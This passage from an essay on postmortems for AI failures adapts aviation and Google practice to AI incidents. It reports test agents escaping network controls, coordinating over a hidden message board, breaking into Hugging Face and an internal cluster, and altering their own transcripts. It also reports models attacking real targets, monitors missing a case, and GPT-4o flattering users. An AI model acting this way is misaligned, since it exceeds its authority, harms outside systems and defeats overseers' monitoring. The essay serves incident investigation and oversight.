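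4. Might a colleague with similar training and experience have done the same in that situation? If not, the person may have been negligent, unless poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, the error is still blameless, but the person may need training or counseling.

The fourth is called the substitution test. Dana, the engineer in the invented chatbot outage, would pass it easily because the reviewer misread the same field. Google's question about a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m. works much the same way, but Google uses it to find a better fix, while Reason uses his test to decide whether punishment is fair.

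The tests leave room for judgment, because someone has to decide what a comparable colleague would have done, and that person already knows how badly things turned out. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that it therefore matters less where an organization sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable conduct than who gets to set it.

### Where the system falls short

Annex 13 does not prevent prosecutions, but it keeps safety investigations separate from them. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, a French court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter over a metal strip that had fallen from a Continental plane onto the runway. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2012. The 737 MAX crashes led to criminal charges against only one individual, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a jury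 acquitted him in 2022. Prosecution has a legitimate purpose, since just culture does not protect recklessness or deceit, and bereaved families want someone to answer for the deaths. But an engineer or mechanic who has watched such a trial may say less to the next investigator.

The party system creates conflicts of interest. Companies that help gather the facts may later have to use them to defend themselves in court. Their representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but the form also acknowledges that the information may end up in a lawsuit. Victims' representatives seldom take part. The NTSB would struggle without the companies' help. Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation that questions the agency's independence, notes that it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. Public files and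 the ban on joining the analysis reduce the companies' influence, but neither can reveal facts that a company never mentioned.

Critics also object to the phrase "probable cause" because it invites a short answer to a complicated question. American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, killing 265 people, after its tail fin broke off. The NTSB's probable cause centered on the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" use of the rudder pedals, and it listed the design of the Airbus rudder system and American's pilot training as contributing factors. American and Airbus, both parties to the investigation, had spent much of it blaming each other. A newspaper with room for only one of the three elements would probably have named the pilot. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a review of the NTSB for the research organization RAND, had already recommended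 a fuller statement of causation. Annex 13 allows countries to list contributing factors without naming a cause, as Indonesia did for Lion Air.

### The norms aviation adds

Aviation's rules add four norms to the ten from Google:

11. Give the inquiry to people who are independent of everyone whose work it examines. Companies with a stake may supply facts and comments but not write the findings.
12. Secure the evidence before anyone can alter it, and limit the use of witnesses' statements for any purpose other than safety.
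13. Let people report errors in confidence to someone who can't punish them, and state in advance what the protection excludes.
14. Publish recommendations addressed to named organizations, set a deadline for a reply, and make the response public.

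## Deciding that a model's behavior needs a postmortem and securing the record

Aviation rules specify in advance which events to investigate, and Google's teams agree on their own triggers for postmortems. An AI lab needs similar criteria for its models' behavior. But most of Google's triggers depend on a service visibly degrading, and a misbehaving model usually keeps answering every request.

### Which triggers carry over

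| Google's trigger | What happens when a model misbehaves | Possible replacement or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime or degraded service | Usually fails silently, because the service stays up | Complaints about one behavior rise above their normal rate |
| Data loss | Carries over if an agent deletes the lab's files, but can miss losses on other people's systems | An agent changes or deletes anything outside its task |
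| The engineer on call steps in | Carries over | A rollback, or an emergency edit to the system prompt |
| Slow resolution | Fails silently if nobody has noticed the problem, because the clock never starts | A long gap between the first known case and its discovery |
| Monitoring failure | Carries over | A user, a journalist or another company finds the problem first |
| A stakeholder asks for a postmortem | Carries over | Testers and outside researchers can ask too |
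| No equivalent | | A model crosses a boundary in testing, even if no harm follows |

Rollbacks and emergency edits are the easiest of these triggers to apply. They leave a dated record, and nobody has to argue about whether the behavior was bad enough to count, because someone has already acted on it. But they come late. Complaints may come earlier for some kinds of failure, but not all. For example, people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery have little reason to report it.

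A boundary crossed in testing can expose a problem before it affects users. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has catalogued 44 cases from testing and real use in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The scores fall into four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A lab could use this scale to require a postmortem above a certain tier, whether or not anyone was harmed.

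The catalogue is less useful for judging how common such cases are. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies shared two anonymously, and 24 came from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three came from an OpenAI blog post, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more. METR also judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but this is limited reassurance because the catalogue could not include cases that nobody caught.

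### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a fuller test. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. **Scope:** Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leak, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even without confirmed harm.
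4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. **Harm:** Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. **Spread:** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

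The result is a decision to escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it. The criteria are for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so a company choosing what to investigate would need lower thresholds. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three were discarded. One discarded case was an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion because AI had not caused the attack, but a company would still have good reason to write a postmortem about it.

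The third and fourth criteria are the most useful to a lab. The third can apply before any harm occurs, whereas Gomez and colleagues found that reporting laws in the EU and California mostly apply only after harm. The fourth covers incidents that look minor individually.

Some harms never occur as a distinct incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Responding to every such conversation would trigger postmortems constantly, but a trigger that required a single grave event might never fire. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring these harms the way banks monitor fraud, by establishing a normal rate and escalating when the rate departs from it.

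Suppose a lab checks 10,000 conversations a day and normally finds about 20 in which the model endorses a user's delusion. Chance alone would typically move that count by four or five (the square root of 20 is about 4.5), so a count of 25 could easily be chance, but 40 would clearly signal a change. The lab should keep its baseline fixed, because a habit that grows slowly, like the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, won't look unusual compared with last week's count. This method only works for behaviors the lab has chosen to count.

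### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a model failure through an alarm that nobody had designed for that purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a system running a hacking test on the morning of 28 July 2026. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, stopped all related tests and isolated the machines.

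AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated searches and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent failures. A human maintainer had refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

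Containment was quick only when measured from the alert. The actions had begun on 25 July, so agents had been at work for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Its general security system caught the agent because it moved data in an unusual way, which would go under "where we got lucky" in Google's template.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

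OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not discover the problem from them. In July 2026, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the dates. In the table below, "the service" is an internal store of software packages, which agents also used as a message board.

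| Date in 2026 | What the agents did, as OpenAI later established | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Left their first file on the service | No response reported |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
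| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | An alert led responders to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service and took it down | Responders found the break-in, saved the service's storage and rebuilt it; the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
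| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

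By 6 July the incident had met at least two of Google's triggers, since a service had gone down and responders had stepped in. The responders investigated it only as an outage and a security breach. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It had repaired the service without addressing the behavior that brought it down, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

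People inside the company already had information that might have changed this. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the 27 June responders had seen it too, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed.

OpenAI only partly explains why nobody passed this on. Its report says such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company is now writing severity-graded triggers for unauthorized coordination between agents, attempts to get around boundaries, and bypassing other organizations' security. But the report doesn't say whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, or why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. One possible reason is that hacking tests are supposed to produce alarming activity, so alerts from them are easy to discount. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that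 shaped its response.

OpenAI's monitoring never detected the Hugging Face break-in. The alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after staff first saw the message board, concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. Responders made the connection to Hugging Face a day later, when they found its credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation.

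### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts, all from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. To save time, it had an AI agent do the search, but the agent missed a batch. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for an outside inquiry by METR. The missed batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

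Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for a closer look. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is good evidence about this one kind of failure, but four known cases are a small test of any search. The first scan would also have dropped a failure that left no sign of internet access. Claude may share blind spots with the other Claude models it was reviewing. When Anthropic tried some new monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

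An investigator also can't rely on a description of how a test was meant to run. In all four incidents, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so a search that skipped every test marked "offline" would have missed them.

### What to preserve

An aircraft operator has to leave the wreckage alone until investigators arrive. A lab can copy most of its evidence, but routine deletion, further training and hurried repairs can destroy the original. When a trigger fires, the lab should therefore suspend deletion and save the following:

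- **The exact model version.** Labs test many versions that they never release. The early Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's January incident may not behave like the model its customers received.
- **Every prompt, with the version of the harness.** In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, the prompt and harness from its coding product could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the rate with simpler research prompts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the agents received, so outsiders can't judge what part it played.
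- **The settings as they really were.** These include the tools, the network access, the safeguards in force and the amount of reasoning allowed. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board.
- **Full transcripts.** Ezell and colleagues warn that public data on incidents leaves out sensitive material such as a model's reasoning and browser history. Anthropic needed the complete text for resampling, in which it reran a model from a chosen point with altered evidence. A summary would not have allowed that.
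- **Training checkpoints and records.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Old training records showed OpenAI that serious cases of unauthorized communication had become more common during one of the runs behind the model mainly responsible. With the checkpoints, a lab can also test when a habit first appeared.
- **Decisions, with their times.** The advice of 27 June not to stop the run is as much a part of the record as anything the agents did. The entry should include who gave the advice and what information they had.

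Responders should copy the evidence before they repair anything. OpenAI saved the old service's storage before its rebuild in early July wiped the message board. After the alert of 19 July, it moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the other copies. This contained the model and kept it available for study.

Forlini reports that agents in the OpenAI incident also altered some transcripts of their own activity, although OpenAI found that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors read. Labs should keep at least one set of logs that the model under test cannot write to. Real users' conversations can be very private, so labs should also limit who may read them and decide in advance when to delete them.

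### Writing a timeline without hindsight

Readers of the OpenAI table know how the incident ended, so the sighting in May and the alert in June look like obvious warnings. But the staff on call in June had only an alert from a hacking test, with no intrusion at Hugging Face to connect it to. A timeline that leaves out what the staff knew at the time may lead readers to blame them.

OpenAI's published timelines make the difference hard to see. Both mostly list what the agents did and omit the May sighting and the 27 June alert, which appear only in the accompanying text. Someone who read only the timelines would conclude that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything until the outage in July.

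Hindsight can also make a repair look better than it is. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But when OpenAI did this retrospective review, it knew what to look for and had tuned the monitor to catch this kind of behavior, so the monitor may still miss an unfamiliar kind of incident.

A better timeline keeps several things apart for each entry: when the event happened, when anyone at the company learned of it, what they took it to mean, and what they did. Investigators should interview people before showing them the reconstructed sequence, because afterwards they will find it hard to remember what they did not yet know. Later discoveries go on a separate line. With the facts that OpenAI has published, the June entry might read:

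On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two questions are still open: what did the staff expect agents in such a test to do, and whom did they tell about the message board? The agents had gained administrator access to the package store the day before, but this was not discovered until later.

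A timeline should treat a company's own statements the same way, keeping the first statement with its date and evidence and adding any correction as a new entry. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models had said. ICAO's preliminary reports largely avoid this problem by sticking to established facts.

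OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts the staff had already received from hacking tests, or how many of those had turned out to be harmless. These figures would help readers judge the June decision. If dozens of earlier alerts had been harmless, the postmortem should examine the alarm, but if this was the first alert, it should examine why the staff had no rule for handling it.

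## Tracing a failure to the software around the model

Once the record is secure, the easiest place to start looking for causes is usually the software around the model. Engineers can quickly undo a change to a server, a setting or a system prompt without retraining the model.

### An ordinary outage

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) failed for much of the afternoon. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to the deployment of a tool for collecting performance data from the company's clusters of servers. The tool's configuration made every server send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that administers the cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers did this at once and overwhelmed it. The servers could otherwise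 have kept working without the control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's addresses.

Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. At 3:16, customers began to notice and engineers identified the cause. Full recovery took until 7:38 because removing the tool required access to the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. The tool had passed a trial the day before, but the test cluster was too small to show the problem. Servers also kept saved copies of the addresses for about 20 minutes, so everything looked healthy while the rollout continued.

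This outage had several contributing causes, but nobody had to wonder which change set it off, and service came back once engineers removed it.

### Three bugs at once

Anthropic had a harder search in the late summer of 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. On 17 September the company published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the three bugs, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, supplies some of the dates:

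- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The problem grew from 29 August and reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic fixed it on 4 September.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors while the model was producing tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.
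- **Faulty token selection.** Before the software picks the next token, it narrows the options to the most probable ones, and on TPUs it used a fast approximate method. A hidden bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, made this method go wrong. Haiku 3.5 was the main model affected, for almost two weeks. Anthropic's notices date what appears to be the same bug to 26 August to 5 September, and add some Sonnet 4 requests and Opus 3.

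Going by those dates, all three bugs were active from 26 August to 2 September, and all three affected Sonnet 4. Two people using the same model could report different symptoms, and fixing one bug would not have stopped the complaints. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chips, so the symptoms varied with the hardware that handled a request.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately throttling the model, while others blamed long conversations or users' own messy code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes similar waves of complaints in 2023 and 2024, which many people attributed to rising expectations. That history helps explain why the first reports looked like normal variation.

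Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline. One reason, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A coding agent that writes a broken line, sees the error message and repairs the line still passes the test, even though the user has waited longer and watched it make the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. The rules protect users and are worth keeping, but they make it more important for a company to give users an easy way to submit a failed conversation.

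### Claude Code in spring 2026

The second Anthropic report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes in the harness and system prompt.

| Change | Dates live | Result of tests before release | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligence, much less delay on most tasks | None published after release |
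| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff use | None published |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first change, which lowered the model's default reasoning effort, worked as designed. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic announced the new default in a pop-up message and let users change it, but most kept it, and many then found the agent less capable. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

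The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The cached copy expires after a period of inactivity, so when a user returned after more than an hour, the software would have to process everything again. Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point, but the bug made the software clear it on every later turn as well. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each clearing also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

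Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because an unrelated experiment on internal servers interfered, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that such a review would have prevented the incident, because by then the engineers knew which change to show the model and which other code it needed.

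The third change was a prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### What users disputed

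Many users were angry about the earlier explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that company executives had first attributed the problems to deliberate improvements, listed in the public changelog. On 6 April Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, called medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the setting the next day.

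Some users also doubted the motive. Anthropic was short of computing power, and a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suspected that it had cleared idle sessions to save money and used latency as "a convenient excuse". The summary of Anthropic's account says the change was meant to reduce delay, while the detailed section says it was meant to reduce the user's cost of resuming. Cheaper requests would also help Anthropic, so neither reason rules out the commenter's explanation.

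A more important dispute is whether the list of causes is complete. A user's analysis of saved sessions found that reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that the program had stopped saving visible reasoning to those files, so the user may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But Cherny also named another change, from 9 February, that let the model decide how long to reason. In a later comment on five transcripts from another user, Cherny wrote that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, although the effort setting was high. Cherny suspected the February change and said the team was investigating. Five transcripts can't establish that this change was a cause, but the report of 23 April doesn't mention it, even to rule it out. Anthropic nevertheless told Nolan that it had documented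 the causes "in full".

InfoQ relays two more complaints. One is that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and the report doesn't discuss this. The other comes from a user who found instructions to be brief still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the length limits Anthropic published, so both accounts could be true. The remaining instructions still matter, because Anthropic says the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

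### Testing one change at a time

These investigations used parts of the same method, which builds on the approach Galinkin recommends:

1. List the recent changes, including those to prompts, hardware, experiments and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on for some users). Prompts are easy to overlook, though xAI has traced failures of its chatbot Grok to them.
2. Run the same tests on versions from before and after the complaints began. If 100 changes shipped in sequence and only one is at fault, testing the midpoint and then halving the remaining range finds it in seven comparisons.
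3. Revert the suspected changes one at a time.
4. Replay real requests that failed, with the same version, settings and hardware. The session's state has to match as well. A replay of the Claude Code bug would have shown nothing unless the session had first been idle for an hour.

Reverting changes can mislead when two of them interact. Suppose changes A and B shipped in the same week:

| Test | If the failure needs both changes | If either change is enough |
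|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the current version | Failure stops | Failure continues |
| Add A to the old version | No failure | Failure appears |

An investigator who only removes changes will wrongly rule out both of them in the right-hand case, and one who only adds changes will make the same mistake in the middle case. Both tests are therefore worth running, and they take little effort when the change is to a prompt or a setting.

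*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an unusually thorough search that OpenAI carried out in October 2025, after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, moved all employees to the setup that customers used, and tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 on. It also re-reviewed more than 100 past code changes and compared the exact tokens that different versions had sent to the model over several months. The comparison turned up two extra line breaks, which proved harmless. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had handled it.

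The team investigating the failure found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they retired it. Quality also fell when the program repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space. One bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

Even this search may have missed a separate regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user, johnzfitch (2026), attributes it to a security change that first shipped in version 0.43, on 1 October 2025. The user reported the regression with benchmarks in January 2026 and says it was fixed the next day. OpenAI had tested versions from before and after the change, so if this account is right, those tests didn't cover whatever the change broke.

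If a failure persists after engineers undo every recent change to the software, the cause is more likely to be in the model itself, for example in behavior that its training rewarded.

### How many runs it takes to see a small fault

Suppose a model passes 70% of the tasks in a test, and a new bug makes 1% of requests fail outright. The pass rate becomes 0.99 × 70%, or 69.3%, a drop of 0.7 percentage points. Ordinary luck can easily move a score that much, so the investigator needs enough runs to tell the two apart. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With pass rate *p* and drop *d*, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly:

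$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.007^2} \approx 67{,}000$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen confidence and power. Because the drop is squared, small faults take many more runs to find. If the model recovers from half of its failures, as Claude sometimes does, the drop is 0.35 points and the number of runs needed rises to about 270,000. A test with 500 runs per version would reliably detect only drops of about eight points or more. Detecting the 3% drop in Claude Code would take about 3,700 runs, if the 3% means three percentage points on a test with the same pass rate.

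The same bug would cause 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day, so it isn't surprising that users noticed these problems first. Gradual rollouts, which Anthropic promised in April for risky changes, use this volume of real traffic to compare the old and new versions.

Looking for the symptom takes far fewer runs than watching the score. If a bug puts Korean words into 1% of English answers, and this otherwise almost never happens, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some faults can be found with even fewer runs. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn criticizing the apparent lack of unit tests in Anthropic's September report. A unit test checks a small piece of code against a known right answer. The token-selection bug looks well suited to one, since engineers can compare the approximate method's choices with an exact calculation. Hearn's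 criticism is fair for that bug, but unit tests are not enough in general, since the caching bug in Claude Code passed them.

### How the two Anthropic reports compare with the norms

Both reports explain the causes of the failures well. They attribute them to systems and decisions without blaming individual engineers, and they describe why the company's checks didn't work. The April report acknowledges that the prompt change passed only because the first set of evaluations was too narrow.

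The reports give less detail about impact. In September, Anthropic gave a peak figure for the routing bug, which was useful because its earlier notice had mentioned only "a small percentage" of requests. The April report gives no count of the users or sessions the caching bug affected, although Google's norms would allow an estimate.

Anthropic's timeline also omits when staff confirmed each problem. According to the published dates, none of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April. If the explanation is complete, complaints should have fallen during those six days, at least among users who had installed the fix. Anthropic could test this by publishing daily complaint counts.

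Neither set of promised repairs has owners or deadlines. In September, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but seven months later its evaluations again failed to show a decline that users could see. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise, because the first faults were in the servers and the later ones were in the harness and prompt. But the April report never mentions the earlier commitments, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic kept them. Some of the April commitments are easier to check, such as running a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

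Anthropic published the April report three days after the last fix but 50 days after the first change, a delay that one technology executive pointed out to LeadDev. The previous September, it had posted an interim notice about two resolved bugs while it was still investigating further complaints, much as ICAO recommends for accidents that attract public attention. In 2026, some of the early explanations came from employees commenting on forums, and the company later abandoned part of what those employees had defended.

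Anthropic also investigated itself both times, so the motive is hard to establish. The internal proposal for clearing idle sessions would probably show whether engineers wanted to reduce waiting times, users' costs or Anthropic's own costs, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

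## Tracing a failure to the model's training

When a failure comes from what a model has learned, engineers can restore the previous model within a day or so. That ends the immediate problem but doesn't tell them what in the training caused the failure. OpenAI made much more progress in tracing the cause when its models began mentioning goblins in their answers than it had after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

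### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model.

The April update's new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. Suppose it gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The combined scores then depend on the weights:

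| Weight of primary signal | Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the primary signal's weight drops below two thirds, training favors the flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

The combined model did well in OpenAI's usual tests, including an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. But the safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Staff also tried the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt something was off, but some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

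OpenAI released an update with good scores even though a few testers had a bad feeling about it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

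### The first explanation and the second

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April. It attributes the problem to OpenAI having "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has no timeline and doesn't mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch. Willison called it "relatively thin".

OpenAI's first explanation suggested that it had chosen a poor signal and needed a better one. Its account of 2 May supplied most of the missing information and described a launch process in which staff noticed something wrong, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the measurements. OpenAI therefore promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

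OpenAI was also less certain about the cause in the longer account. Its "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed, whereas three days earlier it had presented the overemphasis on feedback as the explanation. A preliminary report like those ICAO recommends would have given the dates and the rollback without settling on a cause.

### The May account in Google's template

The fields below come from Google's sample postmortem on the Shakespeare outage.

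| Field | What OpenAI published on 2 May | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | "OpenAI" | Any person or team |
| Status | Rollback complete, investigation continuing | |
| Impact | Kinds of harm, such as flattery, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions | How many people it affected, and how often answers were sycophantic before and after |
| Root causes | Several changes in combination, including the users' ratings and a weaker primary signal | The signals' weights, and any test of each change's effect |
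| Trigger (the event that set it off) | Release of the update | |
| Detection | Two days of watching early usage and feedback | Which measure convinced staff, and whether any alarm went off |
| Resolution | Edit to the system prompt, then a rollback | How much the edit helped |
| Action items | Six changes to the process | Owners, priorities, deadlines and tracking entries |
| What went well | | The whole list |
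| What went wrong | No launch test for sycophancy, too little weight on testers' impressions, poor release notes | |
| Where we got lucky | | The whole list |
| Timeline | Day by day from the release | When staff changed the training, when testers objected and when OpenAI decided to launch |

The account is strongest on causes and on what went wrong, which are the hardest fields for a company to fill in honestly. Its most important gap is under impact, where it doesn't give the rate of sycophantic answers. OpenAI could have estimated that rate by having people or another model grade a sample from each version. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much worse the update was or whether the rollback solved the problem.

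Later reporting suggests that it didn't. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI replaced the April version, which staff called HH, with a version from late March called GG. But GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

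Whether the March version already flattered people affects the search for causes as well as the repair. If it did, changes introduced in April can explain only why the problem got worse. The timeline should also start earlier, because in March Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

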